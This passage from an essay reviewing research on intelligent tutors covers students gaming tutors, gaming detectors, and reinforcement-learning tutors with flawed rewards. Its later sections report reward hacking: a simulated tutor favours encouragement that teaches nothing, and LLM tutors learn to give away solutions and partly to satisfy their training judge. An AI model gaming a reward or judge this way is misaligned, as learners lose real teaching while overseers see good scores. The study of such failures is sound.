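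Their comparison of two tutors in the same biochemistry course is more informative. One tutor gave answers when students pressed it, while the other was supposed to ask only guiding questions until students showed understanding. Students resisted the stricter tutor's guidance about twice as much (0.33 against 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). The stricter tutor came later in the semester, when students were more tired and closer to exams, which may explain part of the difference. But the result fits Khan Academy's experience that students sent more messages trying to get the answer when Khanmigo gave it away less often.

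*Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) found that students using a university chatbot tested its limits most when debugging homework, and that the chatbot, which had no guardrails yet, sometimes gave them solutions. Students can also wait for help without trying. Kristen DiCerbo of Khan Academy told Education Week (2025) that many students answer Khanmigo's questions with "I don't know". If the tutor gives a bigger hint each time, answering this way works much like clicking through a hint sequence.

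Whether asking for answers harms learning may depend on when students ask. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026), 112 German ninth-graders used a general-purpose language model to prepare for a mathematics test. About 24 per cent of their requests were for answers, 22 per cent were for checking or confirmation, and the rest were for explanations or help with a method. On average, the share of requests for answers and confirmation rose during the session, although students had no set problem to finish.

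Students whose requests shifted towards explanations and methods during the session scored higher on the unassisted test than those whose requests shifted the other way. The overall mix of requests did not predict scores once the researchers had taken the pre-test into account. The pre-test alone explained about 16 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the measures of change raised this to about 26 per cent.

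This analysis covered only 89 students and used very short tests. Some students may have asked better questions by the end because they were learning well. Students also had to send at least six messages, so some later ones may have been filler. Still, the result suggests a problem with judging students by how often they ask for answers. A student who asks for an answer early and then works out why it is right can have the same total as one who starts with good questions, then gives up and asks for the answer.

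## Detecting and discouraging gaming

A tutor that could detect gaming could respond, for instance by withholding a hint or setting an extra exercise. Human observers can't watch every student all year, so researchers have built detectors that work from the tutor's logs.

### From log clips to a detector

The usual method starts with short clips of the tutor's log. *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (Levin, Baker and colleagues, 2022) used clips from MATHia that lasted 20 seconds or eight actions, whichever took longer. Each clip listed what the student entered, when and on which step, how the tutor marked it, and the tutor's current estimate of the student's skill. A trained coder then labelled each clip as gaming or not.

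Coders often disagree about which clips show gaming. The two coders in this study reached a kappa of 0.62 on 60 trial clips, just above the field's usual minimum of 0.6. For rare behaviour, a kappa at this level leaves a lot of disagreement. In *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models of Gaming*, Paquette, Baker and colleagues used about 600 clips that two experts had coded separately. One expert found 29 gaming clips and the other found 33, but they agreed on only 19. Even if a detector copied the first expert perfectly, about a third of the clips it flagged would be false alarms by the second expert's standard.

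The next step is to get a program to reproduce the labels. Paquette and colleagues wrote the rules for such a program by hand. They studied how an expert coded clips from the algebra Cognitive Tutor, partly by having her think aloud, and broke her judgements into 19 elements, such as a quick guess or an answer very similar to the last one. They combined these into 13 patterns. In one pattern, a student enters a wrong answer, then quickly enters the same answer in a different part of the problem, where it is also wrong. The program labels a clip as gaming if it contains any of the patterns.

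The alternative is machine learning, as in the boredom detectors. Levin and colleagues gave the algorithm 153 features of each clip. They measured each action in 17 ways, such as how long it took and how many of the last five actions were on the same step, then summarised each measurement over the clip in nine ways, such as its average and maximum.

### New classes and new lessons

A detector saves work only if it can be used where nobody has coded any clips. Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, tested this with a learned detector for a middle-school Cognitive Tutor. They trained it to find students who both gamed and learned little, and measured its AUC for telling them from students who never gamed:

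| Training data | Tested on the same classes or lesson | Tested on the other classes or lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of 2003 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Classes of 2004 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Scatterplot lesson | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Geometry lesson | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The detector still worked fairly well on new classes, although the 2004 students gamed 88 per cent more often than those of 2003. On a new lesson it did little better than chance. Observers hadn't noticed any difference in how students gamed in the two lessons, but the logs differed in detail. In the scatterplot lesson, one of the best signs of gaming was a high error rate on skills that used pop-up menus. In the geometry lesson, one was asking for help several times in a row on skills the student usually got wrong.

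A detector trained on both lessons worked on both, scoring 0.82 and 0.77. But it scored only 0.54 on the 2003 classes, which had used the same scatterplot lesson. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2008) later reported a detector that transferred to both new students and new lessons.

A gaming detector trained on students who learned little may partly detect poor learning, so a correlation between its output and low test scores is not independent evidence that gaming does harm.

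### Hand-written rules against learned ones

Paquette and colleagues compared their 13 patterns with three detectors that used machine learning to find new combinations of the same elements. They built all four from the algebra tutor's logs, then applied them unchanged to a scatterplot tutor from the same family and to ASSISTments. The table gives each detector's kappa with human coders:

| Detector | Algebra tutor | Scatterplot tutor | ASSISTments |
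|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Learned patterns | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Learned from counts of elements | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both learned detectors combined | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Machine learning improved detection in the algebra tutor that supplied the training data, but not elsewhere. All four detectors did worse on ASSISTments, where students can finish a problem with a single answer and so have different opportunities to game the system.

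On a sample of ASSISTments clips with the usual mix of lengths, the hand-written patterns scored 0.23 and the learned detectors between 0.08 and 0.12. This sample contained only 18 gaming clips, so the gap might be smaller with more data. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.89 on the same clips, so it still ranked them well. Its main fault was probably its cut-off for flagging gaming, which a modest number of new labels might correct.

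### Detectors that go out of date

Fitting a new gaming detector requires new human labels, so developers seldom do it. Levin and colleagues tested how much this matters by training four kinds of detector on Cognitive Tutor logs from 2005 and applying them to MATHia logs from 2021. They also trained and tested detectors within each period. The AUCs were:

| Algorithm | Trained and tested on 2005 | Trained and tested on 2021 | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
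|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The decision tree, the simplest method, hardly changed. XGBoost, the newest, fell from 0.76 to 0.33, which is worse than chance. Two times out of three, it rated a clip with gaming as less suspicious than one without. The 2021 data contained only 31 gaming clips, so these figures could easily be off by 0.1, but that is far too little to explain XGBoost's fall.

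Levin and colleagues suspect that the meaning of the data changed between 2005 and 2021. The old XGBoost detector relied heavily on whether the tutor recognised an error as a common mistake. Unrecognised errors may have been a sign of guessing in 2005, but developers later made the tutor recognise more mistakes, so an error that was unrecognised in 2005 could be recognised in 2021. In 2005 the tutor also counted any hint request on a first attempt as a wrong answer, while in 2021 it did so only for the bottom-out hint. The researchers couldn't tell which of these changes mattered, and students had changed too.

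They recommend caution with newer algorithms, which may be more accurate at first but lose accuracy sooner. The results also support collecting new labels. The decision tree trained on 18,737 old clips reached 0.72 on the 2021 data, while a random forest trained on fewer than 600 new ones reached 0.93. The harder problem may be knowing when new labels are needed, because an outdated detector keeps producing plausible numbers.

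Hand-written rules can fail in the same way. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* reports that the 13 patterns, when applied to another algebra tutor, labelled 18 per cent of students' actions as gaming, compared with 3.5 and 6.8 per cent in earlier studies of other mathematics tutors. Students with more detected gaming didn't learn less (a correlation of −0.02), and in one version of the tutor they scored higher on the post-test.

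The cause seems to have been drop-down menus. Students triggered the patterns much more often on tasks with menus, which in that version came late in the course. Better students got further, met more menus and so appeared to game more. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each student's behaviour with that of all students on the same kind of task. The corrected measure was more closely associated with poor learning in three data sets. The researchers had developed the correction by looking for this association in the first set, so the other two provide stronger evidence that it works.

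### Making help slower

One countermeasure that needs no detector is to make students wait for hints. Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, tested this with 60 students using a calculus tutor. They asked 27 of the students to request help only when they really needed it, warned them that hints would be substantially delayed, and made them wait ten seconds for each one. The other 33 got hints at once.

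The students whom the tutor discouraged from gaming asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times for the others. But the two groups' learning gains did not differ significantly. Among the 28 students with the lowest pre-test scores, the discouraged group gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others gained 1.8, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.099).

Students who asked for less help scored higher on the post-test, even after the researchers adjusted for pre-test scores. Murray and VanLehn take this as support for their hypothesis. But cutting help requests by two-thirds didn't detectably raise the average score, as it should have if asking for help were a major cause of low scores. The correlation probably arose because struggling students asked for more help.

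A few students also found a way round the delay. The tutor sometimes offered help unasked when a student selected a step, so these students selected a step, cancelled it and selected it again until help appeared. The tutor offered such help at random on about half of its opportunities, so this would typically take only a couple of tries. *Closing the Loop*, Baker's plan for a later experiment, cites this study as evidence that making gaming harder leads students to find new strategies. The study is a good example of how that can happen, but Murray and VanLehn saw only a few instances.

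MATHia now makes students wait a few seconds between hints. It also gives them full credit for a right answer after the first hint, so they aren't penalized for getting a little help and then thinking.

### Scooter the dog

*Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Baker, Corbett and others, 2006) introduces Scooter, an animated dog controlled by a gaming detector. Scooter looked pleased when students worked properly and displeased when they gamed. It also gave students who gamed extra exercises on the material they had skipped.

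Observers saw 33 per cent of students gaming without Scooter and 18 per cent with it, a large but only marginally significant difference (p = 0.07). Overall learning gains did not differ between the groups, and Scooter's anger had no apparent effect. However, the third of students who received the most extra exercises gained 46 percentage points from pre-test to post-test. The researchers considered this much better than the learning usually associated with gaming, both in their control group and in earlier studies.

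The 46 points are weaker evidence than they seem, because students weren't randomly assigned to get many exercises. They got them for gaming, and students who game tend to start with low scores, which leaves them more room to gain. In the 2004 study described in the previous section, the average heavy gamer could have gained at most 92 points, and the average non-gamer 51.

Low scores also tend to rise on a second test because some of them were due to bad luck, an effect called regression to the mean. If pre-test and post-test scores correlate as weakly as they did in the 2004 study, students chosen for scoring one standard deviation below average on the pre-test would be expected to score about a third of a standard deviation below average on the post-test, even without special help. The effect is probably smaller for students chosen for gaming, since gaming is partly a lasting habit, but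 it is unlikely to be zero.

In the 2004 classes, which didn't have Scooter, heavy gamers gained 36 points, and students who started equally low but never gamed gained 61. The 46 points fall between the two, so the exercises may have made up for some of the harm from gaming. But the 2004 classes had only eight heavy gamers and may have used different tests, so it is also possible that the exercises had no effect.

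The lack of an overall effect is also inconclusive. If the exercises added 15 points for a third of the class and nothing for the rest, the class average would rise by only 5 points, which a classroom experiment could easily miss. A better test would use the detector to identify students who were gaming, then give the exercises to a random half of them.

Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) summarise the experiment in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* as showing that Scooter significantly reduced gaming and improved learning compared with the control group, but neither claim matches the results.

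### Why the detector didn't judge Scooter

The researchers had a detector that could estimate how much each student gamed, but they chose to rely on the observers to measure Scooter's effect. The detector controlled when Scooter reacted, so students had a reason to learn what set it off. If they had found ways to game that it missed, detected gaming would have fallen while actual gaming stayed the same. Baker and colleagues had warned in their earlier paper on transfer that a detector would quickly become ineffective if the tutor's response gave students an incentive to game the detector as well.

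Students could easily evade some of the 13 hand-written patterns used to detect gaming. In the version that Vanacore and colleagues used, an answer within five seconds of the previous action counts as a guess, and a pause of six seconds or more counts as thinking before the attempt. A student who waited six seconds before each guess would avoid the patterns that depend on speed without learning any more.

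A detector can also make an intervention seem to work when no student is trying to fool it. If a tutor intervenes whenever the detector's score is unusually high, some of those scores will be errors, so the next scores will be lower on average even if the intervention does nothing. A control group corrects for this, but not for students learning to avoid the detector. For that, researchers need a measure that doesn't trigger interventions, such as observation or a test without the tutor. The observations weren't a perfect measure either, since the observers could presumably see which students had a dog on the screen.

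Vanacore and colleagues describe two studies in which students gamed less when the system displayed graphs of their behaviour. Neither study measured learning. Vanacore and colleagues suspect that students who game to get through their work may also game to improve their graphs.

### Games and delayed feedback

Another idea is to make the work enjoyable enough that students don't want to avoid it. In an experiment by Richey and others (2021), which Vanacore and colleagues cite, students gamed the system less in a mathematics game than in an equivalent ordinary tutor, and they learned more. The difference in gaming statistically accounted for all of the extra learning. But the experimenters did not randomly assign gaming, so other traits of the students who gamed less could explain part of this result.

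Vanacore and colleagues tested whether such alternatives help the students who are most inclined to game. They analysed a randomised trial with 1,976 American seventh-graders, who spent nine half-hour sessions on one of four algebra programs:

- ASSISTments with hints and feedback during each problem.
- ASSISTments with hints and feedback only after each problem set, and just one attempt per problem.
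- *From Here to There!*, in which students drag symbols around to turn one expression into another.
- *DragonBox*, in which students free a dragon from its box by isolating the box, which amounts to solving for x.

Students could show their tendency to game ASSISTments only if they were in the group with immediate hints. The researchers used the 13 patterns to detect gaming in that group and modelled how it related to test scores and questionnaire answers from before the trial. Since students were randomly assigned, the same model should describe how those in the other groups would have behaved with immediate hints. The researchers used it to estimate each of those students' tendency to game, with random draws for what the model couldn't predict. They could then compare students with similar tendencies across the four programs.

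The estimated effect of each alternative is a straight line:

effect = effect for a student with an average tendency + slope × tendency to game.

Their estimates imply these effects on the post-test, in standard deviations, compared with immediate hints:

| Program | Low tendency (−1) | Average tendency (0) | High tendency (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed hints and feedback | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
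| *From Here to There!* | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| *DragonBox* | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.12 |

Vanacore and colleagues conclude that delaying hints and feedback may benefit students who game, but by their own estimates this applies only to students whose tendency to game is above +1, about 5 per cent of the total. The delay probably harmed the average student. It also didn't make up for the lower scores associated with gaming. With immediate hints, a student at +1 scored about half a standard deviation lower than one at 0.

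The results for the two games differ, so making a lesson into a game is not a reliable remedy. *DragonBox* probably helped the average student, and there is little evidence that its effect depended on the tendency to game. *From Here to There!* may have been worse than ordinary ASSISTments for students inclined to game. Vanacore and colleagues suggest that its abstract goals frustrated these students, but they couldn't test this. They also didn't measure gaming in either game, so the trial doesn't show whether *DragonBox* made students game less. Under the model, the true slopes for delayed hints and *From Here to There!* each have about a 10 per cent chance of having the opposite sign from the estimate.

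One proposal is to withdraw immediate hints only when a student games the system, so that other students would still get them. This is plausible but untested, and it would give students an incentive to fool the detector.

### Redesigning the lesson

The earlier finding that students game some lessons more than others suggests changing the lesson instead of policing the student. Baker planned an experiment on this for a high school in 2011. One group would use an existing algebra lesson that students gamed heavily. Another would use a version with fewer abstract hints and a giant arrow to make the order of the steps clearer. A third would get the same changes plus some text to make the problems more interesting. Baker acknowledged that the added text might have a drawback, because other research suggested that interesting but irrelevant text can make it harder to apply knowledge elsewhere.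 In a later retrospective, Baker described an experiment with a redesigned tutor as still in progress.

The algebra tutor with the drop-down menus offers some indirect evidence. Its developers used students' logs to redesign it with more focused practice on difficult skills, and students learned more from the new version. In the first experiment, the uncorrected patterns suggested that the redesign made students game more, but after the correction for task type, gaming did not differ significantly between the two versions.

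## Tutors that optimise the wrong reward

Learners who game a tutor collect right answers without learning. A tutor can fail in a similar way if its developers have a program learn the teaching policy by trial and error. They must give the program a number to maximise, and it may find ways to raise that number without teaching learners anything.

### Teaching as a decision problem

In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson listed four ingredients of a theory of instruction: a model of how people learn, a list of the actions a teacher may take, a set of objectives, and a scale that puts a cost on each action and a value on each objective. These ingredients fit a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four main parts:

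- The state is what the learner currently knows.
- The actions are what the tutor can do next, such as explain, set a problem or review an old topic.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that an action moves the learner from one state to another.
- The reward is a number that the tutor receives after each action. It combines Atkinson's values and costs.

A teaching policy picks an action for each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy from experience when the transition probabilities are not known in advance.

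In teaching, the state is hidden, so the policy has to work from probabilities. Richard Smallwood's teaching machine led his student Edward Sondik to study planning with hidden states, now a large field. Bayesian knowledge tracing supplies the states and transitions for this kind of planning problem, and the mastery threshold adds an implicit reward.

Atkinson tried the idea on German vocabulary. In his model, each word was unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and the learner could forget a temporarily learned word. The reward was one point for each word the learner knew permanently at the end, and he measured this with a delayed test. Planning a whole course was too hard to compute, so his program planned only one step ahead and chose the word most likely to become permanently learned. Learners taught this way did 108 per cent better than those who got words in random order,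 while learners who chose their own words did 53 per cent better.

Atkinson's reward was close to what a language teacher wants, but it arrived only at the end. *Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Singla, Rafferty and colleagues, 2021) lists such delayed and noisy outcomes among the main obstacles in the field. Another is that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of practice runs, which are easy to get in a computer game but not with students. Both obstacles tempt developers to use a reward they can measure immediately, a simulated student, or both.

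### Where reinforcement learning has helped

A review published in 2019 gathered 41 experiments that compared such policies with other ways of ordering lessons for real learners. In 21 of them, a policy derived from data did significantly better than every alternative tested. Ten found no significant difference, and in one an alternative won. The results depended heavily on what the policy had to choose:

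| What the policy chose | Results |
|---|---|
| Which separate fact to practise, such as a foreign word | Better than the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies |
| Which example of a concept to show | Mostly better than at least some alternatives |
| Which type of activity to use, such as a worked example or a problem | Better in 4 of 10 studies, and better only for weaker students in 4 more |
| Which of several connected topics to teach next | No clear win in any study |
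| Anything, with a goal other than learning | Met the goal in both studies |

The reviewers think policies for facts and concepts did well because their designers could build on good psychological theories, such as those about forgetting and spaced practice. Programs for practising facts did no better than the alternatives if they ignored forgetting, and later programs with better models of memory beat those that used Atkinson's. The one alternative that won was also a program for practising separate facts. It used a detailed theory of memory with settings that had not been fitted to data, and it beat a policy that was fitted to data but used Atkinson's simpler model.

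There is no comparable theory of when to move from number lines to equivalent fractions. The right choice may depend on everything the student has done so far, so a program would need an enormous amount of data to learn it. Also, in most of these studies the tutor taught school mathematics to children who were presumably learning the same topics in class, so it could make less difference.

The successes look less impressive given how weak many of the comparison policies were. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit for all or some students, 17 compared the new policy only with random order or other weak policies. Only about a third of the remaining studies used such easy comparisons. Just 3 of 15 classroom experiments found a clear overall benefit.

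The two remaining studies optimised something other than learning. One policy minimised the time students spent on each problem, and the other maximised the number of levels they completed in an educational game. Both policies succeeded by those measures, but neither result shows whether students learned more. A tutor can save time, for example, by choosing quick problems.

### A tutor that learned to encourage

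In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) built a simulation to study this kind of failure, which AI researchers call reward hacking. It occurs when a trained system scores highly on its stated reward but fails to achieve the designer's aim. The simulated tutor taught 27 Python programming concepts to struggling, average and advanced learners. At each step it chose one of eight actions, such as giving an explanation or setting a challenge. One action, encouraging the learner, raised engagement the most but taught nothing.

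The study compared four agents, meaning programs that learn a policy. One earned reward only for engagement and another only for mastery. A third, mixed agent had a reward weighted 0.5 on mastery, 0.3 on engagement and 0.2 on whether the action suited the learner. The fourth had the same mixed reward but also had to respect prerequisites and keep the work above a minimum difficulty. Each agent taught 30 sessions of 150 steps.

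The mixed agent chose encouragement in 32.6 per cent of its interactions, compared with 25.8 per cent for the agent rewarded only for engagement and 1.9 per cent for the mastery agent.

The reward scales help to explain why a weight of one half on mastery was not enough. Encouragement could raise engagement by 0.8. The researchers multiplied engagement by 3 before applying the weight, so it earned up to

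0.8 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

A typical step that taught something raised mastery by about 0.01, which they multiplied by 100, so it earned about

0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.50.

The teaching step could also earn or lose reward for engagement, but encouragement was the safer choice. (Olukola and Rahimi give its value as 0.24, which omits the factor of 3.) It is hard to predict what an agent will do from the weights without knowing how large each part of the reward tends to be.

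The mixed agent encouraged learners more often than the engagement agent did, but there are two reasons not to make much of this. The engagement agent encouraged learners only a quarter of the time, so it presumably had not fully learned to maximise engagement. Individual runs may also have differed a lot. When the researchers removed the minimum difficulty from the constrained agent, some runs settled on a single action for 85 to 93 per cent of the session, and the action varied from run to run.

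### Measuring how badly the reward went wrong

To compare the agents, Olukola and Rahimi propose a severity index:

index = (agent's reward / highest reward of any agent) × violation score.

The violation score combines how often the agent broke three rules. Mastery had to rise by a small minimum amount over any ten steps, the average difficulty of the actions had to stay above a floor, and engagement reward could not exceed mastery reward by too much. The score is the square root of (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) / 3, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of checked cases in which the agent broke each rule. For the engagement agent the shares were 0.538, 0.708 and 0.677, which gives a score of 0.645.

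| Agent | Share of highest reward | Violation score | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.105 |
| Mixed, with constraints | 0.433 | 0.237 | 0.102 |

The index makes the mixed agent look half as bad as the engagement agent, although it broke the rules almost as often, and nearly all of the difference comes from its lower reward. An agent that always broke every rule but earned only a tenth of the highest reward would score 0.1, slightly better than the constrained tutor. Counting reward makes some sense if the aim is to measure successful cheating, but a student doesn't benefit when a tutor that breaks the rules earns little reward for it. The agents also had different reward formulas, so the index seems to divide points for mastery by points for engagement.

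The constrained agent scored low partly because the researchers forced it to keep to the difficulty floor and then counted that rule in the score. It did about as well as the mastery agent on the other two rules. Its simulated learners gained somewhat more mastery than the mixed agent's, but with ten runs per type of learner, the differences were not statistically significant.

A more basic objection is that the researchers created the loophole by giving one action the largest engagement reward and no teaching value, and the agents found it. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that this is a worst case, since encouragement can keep a struggling student working. The AutoTutor experiments described earlier suggest that it sometimes does. So the simulation can't be used to estimate how often real tutors would behave this way. It does show that an agent can still pursue the proxy after the true goal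 is added to its reward, even when the true goal has the largest weight.

Rewarding mastery alone worked well here because the simulator tracks mastery exactly. A real tutor's reward would have to be based on the tutor's own estimate of mastery, which brings back the problem with the mastery threshold.

### Quizzes for learners who never forget

In another simulation, the model of the learner was at least as much to blame as the reward. Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, a work-in-progress paper on engineering education, had an agent choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing until a simulated learner had mastered every concept. The rewards were:

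- −1 for every step
- +1 for a correct quiz answer
- −0.20 for a wrong quiz answer
- +500 when the learner had mastered everything.

A step with a correct quiz answer therefore left the total reward unchanged, while a step spent on teaching or review lowered it by one point. After training, the agent finished in about 25 or 26 steps, depending on how much detail it received about the learner. A fixed rotation of the three actions took 37 steps. Quizzes made up 36.1 to 38.6 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 33.3 per cent in the rotation.

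Hallmark calls this a "quiz-dominant" policy, which is a strong term for about one extra quiz per run. The agent gave fewer quizzes in total than the rotation did, because it finished sooner. One would also expect only a mild tilt towards quizzes, given how the agent's rewards were set. It valued each future reward 10 per cent less for every step it had to wait, so at the start of a 25-step run, finishing one step sooner was worth about 4 points, compared with 1 point for a correct answer.

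Some of the reported results are puzzling, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much such rewards distort teaching. The policy that chose actions at random took exactly as long as the fixed rotation, with no variation between runs, and the agent's average total reward was only about 125 despite the 500-point bonus.

Review fell to about 30 per cent. The simulated learners never forgot anything, so the agent had no reason to prefer review to any other action, and a reward for mastery at the end of the session would not have given it one. Atkinson's model of learning included forgetting and his reward depended on a delayed test, and a policy needs both to learn that review is worthwhile.

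### Paying for difficulty

If a tutor makes things too easy, an obvious response is to reward it for difficulty. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that is zero if the student gets an item wrong and otherwise equals the item's difficulty minus that of the easiest item. This should lead the tutor to choose the hardest item the student can still solve.

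They estimate the chance of a right answer with the Rasch model, which puts students and items on the same scale. The chance is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability exceeds difficulty. The expected reward is

(difficulty − lowest difficulty) × chance of a right answer.

Suppose the easiest item has a difficulty of −2. For a student with an ability of 0, an item of difficulty 0 earns 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 on average. An easier item at −1 earns 1 × 0.73 = 0.73, and a harder one at 1 earns 3 × 0.27 = 0.81. The item at 0 is in fact the best possible choice for this student. The same calculation for other students gives a less attractive result:

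| Student's ability | Difficulty with the highest expected reward | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.7 | 22% |
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 69% |

The weakest student would fail almost four items in five, while the strongest would get most of them right. This is because the reward depends on how much harder an item is than the easiest one, rather than on how hard it is for the student. A right answer to the easiest item therefore earns nothing, even if a beginner needs to practise it. Girard and colleagues want to keep students in flow, a state of absorbed effort, but a student who fails this often is more likely to give up.

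Girard and colleagues calculated from old logs that their new policies would earn up to 39 per cent more of this reward than the policies that produced the logs. They state that the reward is a proxy for a good balance of challenge and success, not a measure of learning. Their method also assumes that each student's ability stays the same throughout the record, so their calculations don't account for learning.

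### Paying for estimated learning

A reward based on what students are likely to learn has done better with real people. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lectures and chatbot. Half got a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, and the other half got problems that an algorithm chose for them.

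The algorithm estimated each student's starting performance, learning speed and likely maximum performance. Because beginners in programming rarely get a solution right the first time, it didn't rely only on whether answers were correct. A language model also judged how many serious attempts the student had made and whether the student was asking the chatbot about concepts or just for the answer. Before each problem, the algorithm simulated many possible sequences of difficulty levels, picked the one with the highest predicted performance, and set a problem at the first level in that sequence.

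The students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those with the fixed sequence on a written exam, taken in person without AI. The comparison covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, because the researchers excluded students who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others. Dropout rates were similar in the two groups. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that the students were volunteers, and that those who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed sequence.

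This is better evidence than any simulation can give, and it goes against the general finding that policies for connected topics rarely beat a sensible fixed order. But the algorithm had an easier job than most, because students took the ten modules in a set order and it chose only how hard the next problem should be. The researchers' analysis suggests that students learned more because they engaged more with their practice. Even if engagement is a good sign that teaching is working, it may be a bad thing to maximise.

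In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) based their reward on theories of learning instead. Their agent decided when students answering questions about three short texts could start using a chatbot. It earned reward when students finished tasks, when they got access after struggling, and when they used AI on some tasks but not others. It lost reward when students took a long time or got access too early. The researchers trained the agent on simulated students, then tested it on 105 real ones.

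On a later test without AI, students scored 5.11 out of 8 if the agent controlled their access, 4.03 if they could always use the chatbot, and 5.25 if they never could. Rotter and colleagues conclude that well-timed access improves learning more than unrestricted access does. But the simplest explanation is that students learned more when they used the chatbot less. Students whose access the agent controlled made 2.5 requests on average, and 43 per cent of them made none, while students with free access averaged 11.3. The study had no group that got access at random times, which would have shown whether the agent's timing mattered. The researchers also assigned conditions to whole sessions, and there were only nine, so one unusually good or bad group could have affected the result.

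### Training a language model to teach

A language model's actions are whole sentences, so it has many more ways to earn a reward than an agent with eight possible actions. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to tutor another model that played the student. After each conversation, the student model tried the same mathematics problem several times. The tutor's reward was the share of right answers, minus a penalty if a judge model found, in any of several checks, that the tutor had given away the solution or otherwise taught badly.

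| Penalty | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer nine times out of ten. The reward gave it little incentive to do anything else, because the student could still see the whole conversation during the test. The penalty mostly stopped this, but the solve rate rose less. The figures in the middle of the table are uneven, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also mattered.

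When only the judge's approval was rewarded, the tutor gave away just 3.4 per cent of solutions, but the student's solve rate rose by only 7.6 points. *PEARL* (2026) also uses a judge model, which scores the tutor on qualities such as accuracy, guidance by questions, adaptation to the student and emotional support. These criteria describe good teaching more fully, but the scores are still a model's ratings of a conversation.

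Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to improve the test instead. They had the student model solve a new variant of the problem and hid the tutor's messages, so the student could use only what it had written itself. One might expect this to make it pointless for the tutor to give away answers.

The tutor still gave away solutions. When a small version was trained without any rule against this, it gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations. With a rule that replaced the reward with a fixed penalty whenever this happened, the figure was 31 per cent. The student's gain was nearly the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. Without the rule, giving away the solution earned no extra reward but brought no penalty either, so nothing in training discouraged it.

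The likely cause is that the student was a language model whose weights never changed. It could "learn" only from the text in its context, so a method copied into its notes was as useful as one it had worked out. Human students tend to remember what they work out better than what they copy. The simulated gain was therefore a poor guide to teaching quality. Even tutors that gave away the answer in 83 to 93 per cent of conversations achieved gains of 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for competent tutors.

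The rule against giving answers was not fully effective either. The tutor's rate of giving answers was 31 per cent when measured with a judge model separate from the one used in training, so the tutor may partly have learned what the training judge would accept. The largest version had a lower rate, 9 per cent, but its rate was also 9 per cent before training.

Training also changed how the largest tutor taught, according to a model that sorted its messages into 13 types:

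| Type of message | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Most of this is what a teacher trainer would hope for, and the model asked for justifications without being told to. But it also stopped asking students to work independently entirely. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help, which benefits students over many problems. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so the training didn't reward the tutor for making itself unnecessary. It didn't reward encouragement either, which was one of the most frequent actions of the mixed agent in Olukola and Rahimi's simulation.

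### Paying for approval

Developers of general-purpose assistants usually train them on people's preferences between answers. A student who wants to finish their homework would probably rather be told the answer than asked another question, even if the question would help them more in the exam. Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, argue that this kind of training works badly for tutoring because it rewards each reply for its immediate appeal. They propose summarising the student's state and planning over the whole conversation.

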